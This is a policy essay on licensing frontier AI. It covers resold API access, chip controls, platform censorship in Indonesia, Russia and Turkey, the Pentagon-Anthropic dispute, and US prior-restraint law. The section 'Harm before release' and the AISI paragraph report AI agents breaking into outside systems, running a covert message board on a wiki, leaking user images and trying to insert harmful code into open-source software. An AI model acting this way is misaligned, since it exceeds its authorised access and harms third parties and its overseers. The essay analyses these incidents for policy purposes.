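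Britain and the United States cannot make a Chinese developer test its next open model before publishing it. China could, but its filing procedure tests mainly for forbidden content. The American framework of August 2026 also reportedly exempts some open-weight models, so part of this gap in coverage is a policy choice.

### Resold access

Attackers are already using these gaps. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, a warning about attacks by AI agents. The agency had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the attackers were using software originally designed to test an organisation's own defences. The NCSC said attackers' costs had fallen largely because this software was widely available and worked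 with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

A reseller opens an account with an AI company and sells access to other people. The company may see one paying customer when hundreds of people are using the account, some in countries it doesn't serve. Bao and colleagues describe a trade in accounts and intermediary services that began soon after ChatGPT's launch. OpenAI was still detecting traffic from China in mid-2024.

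A licence can do more about resellers than about open models, because every resold request still passes through the provider's computers. The regulator could require the provider to check who its business customers are, look for accounts that seem to be used by many people, and close them quickly. Each measure would also burden legitimate businesses that build products on the model. Resellers would probably move to whichever provider checked least, so the rule would work best if it covered every major provider.

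The NCSC's warning doesn't show how many attacks involved resold access, how many involved open models, or how many would have happened without AI. The agency said that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses and that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. The tools made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, so organisations that neglected basic security had less room for error. Better checks on the release of frontier models would probably have prevented little of this, since the attackers didn't need the best model available.

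### Harm before release

In 2026, several AI companies disclosed that their own models had broken into other organisations' systems before release or during testing. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, by a legal research institute, lists some of the incidents:

- A group of 700 OpenAI agents broke into secure systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They ran on an unreleased model and a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with fewer safeguards.
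- OpenAI's agents also turned a German wiki into a covert message board, leaked images belonging to 53 ChatGPT users and entered a non-public Medicare portal of the Australian government.
- Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during testing.
- Google said that Gemini had hacked three companies during testing in May.

The Australian government did not learn of the June Medicare breach until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

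Approval at release would have come too late in such cases, because a company trains a model and often uses it internally before asking for permission to sell it. A longer wait for approval could even increase the danger if the company's staff and agents kept using the model in the meantime. To prevent these incidents, a licence would have to cover training and internal use. It could require the company to isolate its test systems from the internet, monitor its agents and report break-ins within days.

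California asks much less of the developers based there. In a guide for technical staff at AI companies, LawAI points out that SB 53 sets no criteria for what the summaries of risk from internal use must contain. The summaries also cover only assessments that someone has made, so a company that makes fewer has less to report.

The state's incident rule might not help. A company has to report an incident that involves death or injury, a catastrophe, or a material increase in the risk of a catastrophe, and LawAI thinks the Hugging Face breach probably did not qualify. Even if it had, the company would have had to supply only the date, the reason the incident qualified, a short description and whether it involved internal use. It could have withheld the logs that show what the agents did.

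Testing for a licence can cause harm. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports that AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions by Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol during one of its evaluations. The worst of these was an agent's attempt to slip harmful code into open-source software. AISI knew of no real-world harm but called the matter a serious security incident. A government that requires such tests of every developer has to secure the places where they take place.

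### Licensing computing power

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which a government can count and nobody can copy like a file. Some advocates of licensing therefore want to control computing power. ControlAI, for example, proposes a licence for data centres. Such a licence could apply before a model exists and could affect foreign developers who need American technology.

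Chinese developers had been able to use Nvidia chips in overseas data centres without importing them. On 19 November 2026, the United States extended its chip controls to require a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster (2026), in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*.

The rule is too new for anyone to have measured its effect. The best indication so far is a report by The Business Times (2026), *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Unnamed sources told the newspaper that Moonshot, the company behind Kimi, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. This forecast is second-hand and describes the worst case, and Moonshot might find other chips.

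Even if the forecast is right, the delay would be modest. Suppose each new Kimi is four months behind the best closed models at release, and closed models keep improving at a steady pace. The latest Kimi would then be seven months behind on average if a new one came out every six months, and ten months behind if one came out every year. The rule would therefore give defenders about three extra months on average, provided no other developer published a better open model in between. The benefit would be larger if the chip shortage also made each new model weaker.

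The rule has no effect on models that people have already downloaded, and running a model takes far less computing power than training one. Its condition concerns customers rather than safety, so a Chinese developer with enough chips from other sources can skip every test for dangerous capabilities, and one that loses its chips works more slowly but no more carefully. The rule also does not cover American companies' own data centres, where the models behind the 2026 incidents presumably ran. A safety licence for computing power would need to cover those data centres too and set conditions on what happens inside them.

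LawAI raises two further problems with chip controls in general. A developer short of chips has more reason to look for better algorithms, including by using AI to improve AI, which may be among the riskiest kinds of research. And the more China expects the United States to hold it back permanently, the less it has to gain from an agreement on safety. LawAI would keep the controls for now to use in bargaining. It proposes that the United States eventually offer China equal access to chips if China agrees to limit AI research done by AI. The United States would have to accept that Chinese models might match or overtake American ones, and LawAI expects strong resistance to that in Washington.

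## How registration is used for political control

Any power strong enough to make AI companies safer could also help a government control what people read and say. Under platform regulation, governments can threaten a company's local employees, send takedown orders through a standing channel, and justify the orders on vague grounds such as "disturbing public order". If the company refuses, they can suspend its registration. They can also enforce the rules selectively and in secret.

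### Threats to local staff in Russia

In 2021 supporters of Alexei Navalny, the jailed Russian opposition leader, ran an app called Smart Voting. It told users which candidate in their district had the best chance of beating the ruling party. Apple and Google removed it from their Russian app stores on 17 September, the first day of a parliamentary election.

Russian officials said the app was illegal because a court had declared Navalny's organisations extremist that June. They accused the two companies of interfering in the election and threatened to prosecute named employees in Russia. The Washington Post later reported that security agents had gone to the home of Google's top executive in Moscow and given her 24 hours to remove the app. Google moved her to a hotel under an assumed name, but the same agents found her there. Within hours, Russians could no longer download the app.

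A threat against local staff works even in a market that brings in little money, where a company might accept being blocked. Google and Apple had staff in Moscow for business reasons, not because of a registration rule. But in July 2021 Russia passed a law requiring foreign internet companies with more than 500,000 daily users in the country to open a local office by January 2022. The law gave the authorities a way to threaten employees of companies that had kept all their staff abroad. Any duty to appoint a local representative creates the same risk.

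Indonesia has applied milder pressure. In March 2026 its communications minister, Meutya Hafid, led an unannounced visit to Meta's Jakarta office. *Indonesian government confronts Meta over compliance* (Khalisha, 2026) reports that the minister blamed Meta for failing to curb gambling, disinformation, slander and hate speech. The government put Meta's "compliance rate" with its notices at 28.47 per cent.

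### Indonesia's four-hour deadline

The Indonesian ministry sends platforms takedown orders through SAMAN, a system it launched in February 2025, according to The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia’s digital tightrope* (2026). A platform that misses the deadline of 4 to 24 hours can be blocked or fined up to 500 million rupiah (about $29,000) per item, according to Global Voices' *Indonesia and the politics of platform governance*. On 13 March 2026, nine days after the visit to Meta, the minister signed Decree 127. The decree classes disinformation and hate speech as content that disturbs public order and gives platforms four hours to act, as Seasia's *Indonesia sets 4-hour deadline for platforms to remove hate speech, disinformation* explains.

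These penalties give a platform little reason to contest an order. Even if it thinks a post is legal and sees only a 10 per cent chance that the ministry will impose the full fine for leaving it up, the expected fine is about $2,900, far more than almost any single post earns in advertising. The platform also has little time to consult a lawyer or ask the author for evidence, because it must comply within four hours, even if the order arrives at midnight.

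The definitions in Indonesia's rules are also unclear. Masgustian, a researcher at Universitas Gadjah Mada, told Global Voices that even government agencies disagree about what "terrorism" and "harmful content" mean. The Indonesian policy institute CIPS notes that the rules give no clear guidance on political criticism or satire.

The ministry soon used the new decree against Magdalene, a feminist news outlet in Jakarta. On 30 March, Magdalene posted on Instagram about an acid attack on the human rights activist Andrie Yunus. The military police had announced four suspects, but a team of legal advocates had identified 16, and the post showed security camera images of their faces. A few days later, Magdalene's editors noticed that people in Indonesia could no longer see the post. Instagram said it was complying with a legal request from the ministry (Dewi and Hermawan, 2026, *Meta restricted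 Indonesian news outlet for acid attack coverage*).

Alexander Sabar, the official who had pursued Wikimedia over its registration, said the post could mislead the public and raise groundless suspicions "that may trigger distrust toward state institutions". The ministry could use that reasoning against almost any investigation of official wrongdoing. The suspects' privacy might have been a better argument, since the police had not named most of them, but Sabar did not give that reason.

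Three larger outlets, Tempo, Kompas and Tirto, had covered the same findings, but the ministry asked Meta to restrict only Magdalene's post. Sabar defended the restriction by pointing out that Magdalene was not on the Press Council's list of verified media. The law does not require outlets to join this list, and only 1,136 of the country's thousands of outlets were on it in December 2025. The ministry withdrew the restriction within days, after press groups protested.

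### Counting the removals

On 17 August 2026 a coalition including the digital rights group SAFEnet and the media monitor Remotivi launched a public reporting system for such cases, according to EU SEE's *CSO coalition challenges content takedowns under Prabowo*. On 12 November the two groups announced that they had recorded 127 items that platforms had restricted or removed by 8 November. They attributed 94 of these to ministry requests. The most common subjects were criticism of President Prabowo Subianto and criticism of officials and the government, with 32 items each (Alfianto, 2026, *127 Konten Kritis Dibatasi di Medsos, 74 % Dikaitkan dengan Permintaan Komdigi*).

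Another 13 items were about forest fires, according to *Monitoring figures on social media takedowns in Indonesia* (2026). They included two posts on X that criticised the president's slow response and one that mourned the animals in a fire at Way Kambas. X told the users that the ministry had requested action over allegedly unlawful content. In October the government had denied censoring posts about the fires (Hanung, *Govt denies censoring wildfire posts on social media*, 2026).

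The count includes only cases that people chose to report. SAFEnet calls it the tip of the iceberg, because some people are too frightened to fill in the form. The method also skews the results towards politics, because someone whose criticism of the president has disappeared is far more likely to contact a rights group than someone whose gambling advertisement has. The release therefore shows that platforms restricted political criticism, and that some of their notices named the ministry, but not what share of the ministry's orders are political. The total had risen from 73 in two months, which may partly reflect more people learning about the form.

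Of the 4.2 million items the government says it removed between October 2024 and April 2026, over 3.29 million involved gambling and about 798,000 pornography, according to ANTARA's *Govt removes 4.1 million illegal content items to secure digital space*. These figures are hard to reconcile with EU SEE's suggestion that weak enforcement against gambling supports the charge of selective censorship. But they leave roughly 110,000 items on other subjects, more than a thousand times the number that SAFEnet and Remotivi attributed to the ministry. Thousands of political posts could therefore have been removed even if they were a tiny share of the total.

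Meta's figures also support the ministry's emphasis on gambling. Meta's *Indonesia*, a page of its transparency reports, lists over 27 million restricted items, the vast majority for alleged gambling violations that Meta had to find for itself. Meta restricted only about 24,000 items after ministry reports about gambling and the sale of regulated goods. It also restricted 51 items on Threads, for which it names no subject. The figures run to December 2025, before Decree 127 and the dispute over the fires.

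In response to the November release, Mediodecci Lustarini, a senior ministry official, called outside monitoring part of democracy and offered to compare the ministry's records with the groups' reports, according to Alfianto (2026), in *Ramai Pembatasan Konten Kritik, Komdigi Ajak SAFEnet dan Remotivi Cocokkan Data*. Lustarini said that the ministry could not yet confirm which cases made up the 94 and that its own count could be higher or lower, and conceded that moderation errors were possible. A week later another official, Fifi Aleyda Yahya, said that law enforcement agencies help verify content before the ministry cuts access, and that the ministry would work with platforms to restore anything it had restricted by mistake (Sriyono (2026), in *Kemkomdigi Terbuka Terima Masukan terkait Pemblokiran Akses Konten*).

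Opening the ministry's records would settle much of the dispute, because the two sides could check each of the 94 posts against a log that the ministry says nobody can alter. Neither side appears to have published such a comparison.

On 29 September 2026 Indonesia's Constitutional Court ruled that the government must send a digital or written notice, with reasons, before it cuts access to content. The judges thought this would help those affected understand the decision and challenge it, according to Wisesa's *MK* (2026). Five years earlier the same court had refused to require a written decision before access was cut, because officials could not issue one as fast as unlawful content spreads (Constitutional Court of Indonesia's *Provision on Internet Restriction Declared Not Unconstitutional* (2021)). In November the government was preparing a system for sending the notices but had not said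 when it would start.

### TikTok's suspended registration

Indonesia suspended TikTok's registration on 3 October 2025 and restored it a day later, after the company handed over data. The dispute concerned livestreams from 25 to 30 August, during protests against lawmakers' privileges and police brutality. Ten people died in the unrest.

The ministry had asked TikTok for information on traffic, streaming and income, including the number and value of gifts viewers sent to streamers. It summoned TikTok on 16 September and gave it a week to comply. TikTok supplied only part of the data and said its internal policies prevented it from giving the rest. The ministry relied on the data-access duty in Regulation 5, according to VOI's *TikTok PSE List Signs Frozen For Not Fulfilling Data Requests*.

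According to AP's *TikTok gets its Indonesian operating license back* (2025), Sabar said the government needed the data to trace accounts linked to online gambling that had made money from livestreams during the protests.

Critics feared that the Indonesian government was gathering information about protesters. In *APAC (Indonesia)* (2025), the Human Rights Foundation said it was deeply concerned that TikTok was willing to give the government data on protest livestreams. Alia Yofira, a researcher at the Indonesian group Purplecode, told Global Voices that demonstrators had used social media to document police brutality and share information about closed roads and first aid.

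The ministry's explanation is plausible, because records of gifts would help investigators find gambling accounts. But gambling goes on all year, and the ministry asked about the six days of the protests. Sabar described what TikTok finally supplied as data on traffic and monetisation, so it is unclear whether the data identified individual users. If it did, the same records could help identify both gambling accounts and protesters, because a protester who filmed the police may also have received gifts.

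Indonesians could still open TikTok during the suspension, so the ministry got the data without the public anger that a block would have caused. Earlier, on 30 August, TikTok had switched off livestreaming in Indonesia for several days. The ministry had summoned TikTok beforehand, but the company called the decision voluntary and the government denied giving a direct order. If officials did ask for it in private, they left no order for users to challenge in court.

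### Twitter before Turkey's 2023 election

On 12 May 2023, two days before Turkey's presidential and parliamentary elections, Twitter announced that it had restricted some content in the country to keep the service available there. It later said it had restricted four accounts and 409 tweets under Turkish court orders. People outside Turkey could still see them. Twitter said it had received what it understood to be a final warning that the authorities would slow the whole service.

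Elon Musk, by then Twitter's owner, said the choice was between slowing all of Twitter and limiting access to some tweets. The threat was credible because Turkey had slowed Twitter that February, when survivors of an earthquake that killed tens of thousands of people were using it to call for help. Turkish officials could also say they were enforcing court orders, which other platforms had obeyed.

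Jimmy Wales, a founder of Wikipedia, pointed out that Wikipedia had refused similar demands from Turkey and won in the country's Constitutional Court. But Wikipedia was blocked there for almost three years, until 2020. A company that goes to court two days before an election may win, but long after the vote. The 409 tweets don't show whether the restrictions changed any votes. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan won the run-off two weeks later by about four percentage points.

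### Control without registration

Governments censored online services before they required registration. Turkey blocked Twitter for two weeks in 2014, six years before its rule on local representatives, and Indonesia blocked Reddit years before it issued Regulation 5. Cambodia clashed with Meta in 2023 over a matter unrelated to registration. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions, recommended suspending the account of Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, for six months because he had threatened opponents in a Facebook video. Cambodia banned the board's members from the country. Meta removed the video but did not suspend the account, and many analysts thought the company wanted to avoid a worse conflict, according to Global Voices.

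Governments can also target the speaker instead of the platform. In August 2025 Indonesian authorities arrested Khariq Anhar, a student activist who had promoted the protests on Instagram, under the law on electronic information (SAFEnet's *Statement on Digital Repression During the August 2025 Indonesian Protests*). A year later the Constitutional Court struck down the crime of insulting the government, according to *MK Nyatakan Pasal Penghinaan terhadap Pemerintah Bertentangan dengan UUD, Ini Pertimbangannya* (Ilham, 2026). SAFEnet also reports that anonymous callers threatened people who had criticised the government's response to the 2026 fires, but it does not say who the callers were.

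Registration may change how governments exercise political control, but the record doesn't show that it causes that control. When Turkey blocked all of Twitter in 2014, it angered millions of users, and the Constitutional Court soon ruled against the block. In 2023 the platform hid a few hundred tweets, and everyone else kept using it. A government can have individual tweets hidden far more often than it can block a whole platform. But Twitter's new owner may have mattered as much as Turkey's rules, so even this comparison is weak evidence about the effect of registration alone.

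Press licensing is a stronger reason for worry. Under President Suharto, who ruled Indonesia until 1998, newspapers needed a government licence. In 1994 the information ministry closed the magazine Tempo and two other publications by revoking their licences. Suharto's government had other ways to silence a newspaper, but revoking a licence let it do so without a trial. Indonesia abolished these licences in 1999, as Dewi and Hermawan note.

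### The US dispute with Anthropic

The United States has no registration rule like Indonesia's, but its government has other kinds of power over AI companies. In early 2026 the Defense Department and Anthropic were arguing over a contract. Anthropic's terms barred using its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, but the department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose.

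Anthropic refused to drop the two limits. On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that his department would designate the company a "supply chain risk", which lets the department exclude a supplier from defence work, including work by other contractors.

The government argued that a private company should not decide which lawful operations the armed forces may carry out. Officials said they had no plans for either of the uses Anthropic feared, and that existing law and policy restricted both. In court, the government added that Anthropic might alter or disable its model during a military operation if it thought the department had crossed one of the company's limits, and an army does have good reason to avoid a supplier that could do that.

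Anthropic replied that it was being punished for its views, and that Congress had meant the power for cases of sabotage by foreign adversaries. The department could have ended the contract and bought from someone else. Hegseth had also threatened to use a 1950 law to force Anthropic to supply Claude on the department's terms, which is hard to reconcile with calling the company a security risk.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two statutes, and the first rulings differed. On 26 March a federal judge in California blocked one designation and Trump's instruction to agencies while the case continued, finding that the government had probably retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the other designation, giving more weight to the military's needs in wartime than to one company's financial losses.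 Neither ruling was final, and in August the administration was still fighting in federal court to apply the label, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* by the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party.

The designation bears on licensing, although it wasn't a licensing decision, because the government wanted Anthropic to remove restrictions that the company considered safeguards. An agency that could refuse a licence until a developer added safeguards could use the same power to make the developer remove them.

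### The order against "woke AI"

In July 2025 Trump signed an executive order against what it calls "woke AI". It requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful, which includes acknowledging uncertainty, and ideologically neutral. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

The administration could point to Google's Gemini, which had drawn some German soldiers of the Nazi era as Black or Asian. Google apologised and paused the model's generation of images of people in February 2024. The order says the government should not spend public money on models that sacrifice accuracy to ideology. It also says the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market, and it lets companies show compliance by disclosing a model's instructions and test results.

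Critics object that officials will decide what counts as neutral. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology to keep out of answers but names no conservative equivalent. The order could also affect people outside government, because developers sell much the same model to everyone and may find it cheaper to adjust that model than to maintain two versions. Outsiders can't easily tell whether any developer has adjusted its model for everyone.

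Under a purchasing rule, a developer that refuses a condition loses one customer, though a very large one. If a licence contained the same condition, the developer would have to comply or close. The Center for American Progress fears that officials could make such demands secretly before a release, but it gives no example.

### Were the June export controls retaliation?

The contract dispute led some critics to see the June 2026 controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as another punishment. The Center for American Progress cites the "bad blood" between Anthropic and the administration, along with the president's record of retaliating against opponents. But it accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar.

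Several facts fit poorly with a plan for revenge. Anthropic itself says that the government had approved Fable's release and that the complaint about its safeguards came from Amazon, an investor with no obvious reason to hurt the company. The Commerce Department says it acted on an evaluation of the risks, and it lifted the controls within three weeks. The White House also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6.

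However, officials gave OpenAI time to negotiate and Anthropic only 90 minutes, perhaps because Fable was already on sale and GPT-5.6 was not. Hostility towards Anthropic may still have made officials quicker to use their harshest measure. Nobody has published direct evidence of this, and Commerce has not published the analysis that might rule it out.

The Center for American Progress describes two hypothetical cases. In one, the government makes the Republican National Committee a "trusted partner" with early access to a new model before an election and leaves out the Democratic National Committee. In the other, officials hold back one company's model to help a competitor in which the president's family has invested. Outsiders would have trouble detecting either because the framework the administration adopted in August 2026 is secret.

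### Instructions that change a model's answers

Censorship is harder to detect in a chatbot's answers than on a platform. When a platform hides a post, its author may notice, and people abroad can often still read it. SAFEnet and Remotivi could count 127 cases because each one left somebody to complain. A chatbot's answer has no such author, and users see fluent text with no sign that anything is missing. A developer can change what a model tells every user, or every user in one country, by adding a sentence to the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation.

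xAI's Grok has shown how far one change can reach. In May 2025 it began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects. The company blamed an unauthorised change to its system prompt. No government is known to have been involved, and users noticed quickly because the answers were so strange. A subtler instruction, for example to describe police violence at a protest as disputed, could last much longer.

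Researchers can look for such changes by asking the same questions repeatedly, but small changes are hard to detect. Suppose a chatbot normally refuses 10 per cent of questions about a protest, and a new instruction raises this to 30 per cent. With a standard statistical test, a researcher would need to ask about 60 questions before the change and 60 after it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. If refusals rose only to 12 per cent, the researcher would need about 3,800 each time. Even a clear result wouldn't show whether the developer had followed a government order or changed the model for its own reasons.

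Vague rules could also do more damage when applied to AI developers than to online platforms. A developer can't take down a single answer the way a platform takes down a post, so it may make the model avoid the whole subject. That would affect private work as well as public speech, since people use chatbots to draft leaflets, summarise news reports and ask about their rights when the police stop them.

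Requiring approval before release would give officials a chance to ask for political changes. Chinese testers already assess a model's political answers along with other risks, and can send the model back for retraining. In a country with a narrower safety law, an official could still raise a political complaint in a meeting about cyberattack risks. A developer waiting for permission to launch would have a strong reason to agree and keep the request quiet.

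If officials asked a provider to change its model's answers, employees could leak the request, and users could compare the answers with those of a competitor's model. That comparison would be less useful if every major provider needed a licence from the same government, because officials could ask all of them for the same change. Users could still compare the answers with those of an open-weight model they had already downloaded, which the government could not alter.

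## Legal limits on a licensing power

English governments once had the kind of power over printing that a licensing authority would have over AI models. For most of the period from 1538 to 1695, printing a book in England required an official's permission. Under the Licensing Act of 1662, books on politics needed approval from a secretary of state, books on law from the Lord Chancellor, and books on most other subjects from bishops. The act also capped the number of master printers in London and let officials search for illegal presses.

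The House of Commons let England's press licensing act lapse in 1695, mostly for practical reasons. Members objected to the fees, the searches and the monopoly that the act gave the printers' and booksellers' guild. Authors could still be prosecuted for what they published, but lawyers came to see the freedom to publish without prior permission as the core of press freedom, and the jurist William Blackstone defined it that way in 1769.

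American courts adopted this distinction. They call a legal bar on future speech a prior restraint and presume that it violates the First Amendment. In a trial, the prosecutor has to prove the case in open court, about something the public has already seen, whereas a censor works in private and has to guess what harm a publication will do. People also blame censors for what they let through and seldom for what they stop, which gives censors a reason to block too much. A similar incentive may lead Chinese developers to make their models refuse too much.

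The legal preference for punishing speech after publication, rather than restraining it beforehand, rests on the assumption that society can survive the publication. Supporters of AI licensing dispute this assumption because they think some accidents would be too large to survive.

The Supreme Court has left some room for the government to block publication in extreme cases. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), it overturned an order that closed a newspaper, but said that a government at war could stop publication of the sailing dates of troop ships. In 1971 it refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal analysis by researchers at two AI safety organisations, presents the test from that case as whether publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". Those words come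 from a separate opinion by two of the nine justices, so they carry less authority than Mark and Scher suggest.

In 1979 a federal judge stopped a magazine, The Progressive, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. A newspaper then published similar material, which left the order with no secret to protect. The government dropped the case, so no higher court ruled on it.

### Permits and informal pressure

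In *Lovell v. City of Griffin* (1938), the Supreme Court struck down a Georgia city's rule against distributing literature without the city manager's written permission, because it gave the manager complete control over what people could distribute. Alma Lovell, a Jehovah's Witness, had handed out religious pamphlets without applying for a permit, and the Court said she did not have to apply. A developer could likewise challenge a licensing law without first applying for a licence and being refused.

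*Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) concerned a cinema owner who showed a film without submitting it to the state's censors. The state admitted that they would have approved it. The Court allowed film licensing only under certain conditions. The censor must either license the film or go to court within a short, fixed time, a judge must decide quickly, and the censor must prove that the law does not protect the film.

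Lakewood, Ohio, let its mayor refuse permits for newspaper vending boxes on public property as long as he stated a reason, and "not in the public interest" was enough. In *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer Publishing Co.* (1988), the Supreme Court struck this down because a newspaper that needed the mayor's permission every year might soften its coverage, and nobody could prove that it had. The justices contrasted the rule with ordinary building permits, which officials can rarely use to censor anyone. An AI licence would fall between a newspaper-box permit and a building permit.

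In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Court considered government pressure that involved no permit. The National Rifle Association said that Maria Vullo, then New York's chief financial regulator, had offered to overlook an insurer's unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The justices ruled unanimously that this, if true, would violate the First Amendment. Officials may try to persuade a company but may not threaten it to suppress somebody's speech. An appeals court later held that Vullo did not have to pay damages because the law had not been clear enough at the time.

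*Vullo* seems to fit the White House's request that OpenAI limit GPT-5.6, although OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary and officials were worried about cyberattacks, not the model's opinions. A company that wants to stay on good terms with the government is unlikely to sue it, and users would struggle to sue instead. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Court held that people who accused officials of pressing social media companies to remove posts had no standing to sue, because they could not link particular officials to particular removals.

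### Are AI models speech?

These cases protect AI developers only if a licence for a model restricts speech. The Supreme Court does not appear to have decided that.

People who say the First Amendment covers a chatbot's output can point out that the output is language and that people use it to learn, argue and write. The First Amendment also protects listeners. The Supreme Court ruled in 1965 that Americans have a right to receive foreign propaganda by post, although its foreign authors had no such right. In 2024 it treated a social media company's choices about which posts to show as a form of expression. A developer that decides how its model should discuss abortion or a war makes similar choices.

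Mark and Scher accept part of this view. They divide a model into parts:

- Training algorithms are probably protected, because engineers write them in readable code and discuss them with each other.
- Weights, the numerical parameters that training produces, are probably not. They are instructions to a machine, and nobody uses them to express an idea to another person.
- Outputs are probably protected as the speech of the person using the model, but not as the model's own speech.

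The argument about weights relies partly on *Bernstein*, a 1990s case about export controls on encryption. Daniel Bernstein needed a government licence to publish the code of an encryption program. In 1999, a panel of the federal appeals court in California ruled that this requirement was a prior restraint, because cryptographers used such code to exchange ideas. Mark and Scher write that the court denied protection to object code, the version that only a machine reads, and they compare weights to it. But the judges expressed no opinion on object code, because the case did not involve any. The full court later withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, but the government loosened its rules before the rehearing.

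*Bernstein* is more relevant to licensing than to weights. The judges objected that officials could refuse an export licence on vague national security grounds, with no firm deadline and no review by a court. The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had much the same defects.

Even if model weights are not speech, requiring a licence to release them could still be a prior restraint, because a government that can block a model's release can also keep people from reading its answers. Paper and ink are not speech either, but in 1983 the US Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on them because it fell on a few large newspapers.

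Judges may still see chatbots differently. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, declined at that early stage to treat a chatbot's output as speech. Mark and Scher advise legislators to assume strong speech protection anyway, so that a court does not overturn the law after the regulator has started work. That is sensible advice, because a safety law has no effect while a court has suspended it.

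### How an approval rule could survive

Mark and Scher think a court would probably allow a rule requiring approval before release. They classify it as an administrative prior restraint, like film licensing. Such restraints are legal if officials follow clear standards, decide promptly, allow a court to review refusals and bear the burden of justifying them.

The strictness of a court's review would depend on what the regulator tests. A rule that applies regardless of what a speaker says, such as a limit on noise in a park, need only be closely related to an important government interest. A rule that depends on the message must serve a compelling interest and restrict little more speech than necessary. Courts strike down most rules that they review under this stricter standard.

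Mark and Scher hope that some safety tests would count as content-neutral, because they check for conduct such as seeking power or breaking into computers. They admit that testing whether a model explains how to make a pathogen depends on the meaning of the model's words, so such a test would probably face the stricter review. The Supreme Court has occasionally upheld laws under that standard. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Court let the government stop an American group from teaching peaceful conflict resolution to two organisations on the US list of terrorist groups. The government did not have to show that either organisation was about to attack the United States.

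Mark and Scher argue that publishing a dangerous open-weight model would help terrorists in a way similar to the support at issue in *Holder*. The comparison is strained because that case concerned help a group gave directly to known terrorists, and the Court stressed that people could still speak independently. Anyone can use an open-weight model, and most of its users are harmless. The argument would be stronger for a model that had already given a tester step-by-step help with a weapon.

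Critics also point out, as Mark and Scher describe, that training a model to pass one kind of test can change how it behaves elsewhere. In one experiment, models trained to write insecure code gave malicious answers in conversations unrelated to code. Safety training can also strengthen political biases. A regulator could therefore change a model's political answers by accident, and a developer could reasonably call that censorship.

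The burden of proof is the hardest point to reconcile with safety licensing. Mark and Scher want developers to demonstrate safety before regulators let them proceed, as drug companies must. But one of the four conditions they list for a legal restraint is that the government must justify a refusal. A legislature could split the burden by requiring the developer to run the tests and hand over the results, and the government to prove to a judge that those results justify a refusal. If the evidence was unclear, the developer would win. ControlAI, which wants to ban systems without a robust argument for their safety, would presumably reject this.

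Secrecy rules for research would face an even higher legal standard than a requirement to get a product approved. Mark and Scher think courts would treat them like the order against publishing the Pentagon Papers. That would matter if the National Security Agency turned its proposals on cryptography into binding rules. Suppressing a working method for breaking a common code might meet the standard, but suppressing a theoretical advance that would threaten nobody for years probably would not.

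### Rules for companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal to regulate large developers instead of individual models also has a constitutional advantage. A duty to guard weights against theft, isolate test systems from the internet or report a break-in applies to what a company does, and officials can enforce it without reading a model's answers. In *Lakewood*'s terms, such duties are closer to a building permit than to a permit for newspaper vending boxes.

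The advantage would disappear if the penalty for poor security were losing the licence instead of a fine. Developers could also cite the Minnesota tax case, since a law that covers only four or five companies can look like a way to punish them. A government would need to show that these companies create the danger, which it could probably do more easily than Minnesota could for newspapers.

Even a duty to publish information can raise First Amendment problems. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they handled hate speech and disinformation, because it forced them to speak on disputed political subjects. A requirement to report whether a model can help make a pathogen is less open to that objection.

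American doctrine doesn't bind the other governments that register platforms. The European Convention on Human Rights expressly lets states license broadcasters and cinemas, but the court that enforces it examines prior restraints closely. In 2012 the court ruled against Turkey for blocking all of Google Sites to stop one website. It said such a block needs a law that tightly limits its scope and gives people an effective way to challenge it. These requirements resemble the American ones, so much of what follows could apply in Europe too.

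### Designing a safety licence

The cases suggest seven rules for a licence that is hard to use for censorship. Each has a cost to safety.

The law should list the dangers that justify refusing a license and define them narrowly, for example as substantial help in making a biological weapon. China publishes its list of risks, but the American framework of August 2026 is secret. Developers can use a published list to work out what to train for, and the list may omit dangers that nobody has thought of yet. A regulator can make it harder to train for the tests by publishing the categories and pass marks but keeping the questions secret. It would also need a way to add new dangers quickly, which would give officials back some of the discretion that the list was meant to remove.

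Regulators should also have a deadline, or they could block a model by never answering. It is difficult to decide what should happen when they miss it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a regulator can test two models at a time and needs 30 days for each, or about 24 models a year. If companies submit 40, a rule that treats silence as approval would let 16 reach the public untested. If silence counts as refusal, those 16 would stay off the market because the regulator has too few staff. A legislature that chooses the first rule has to pay for enough testers.

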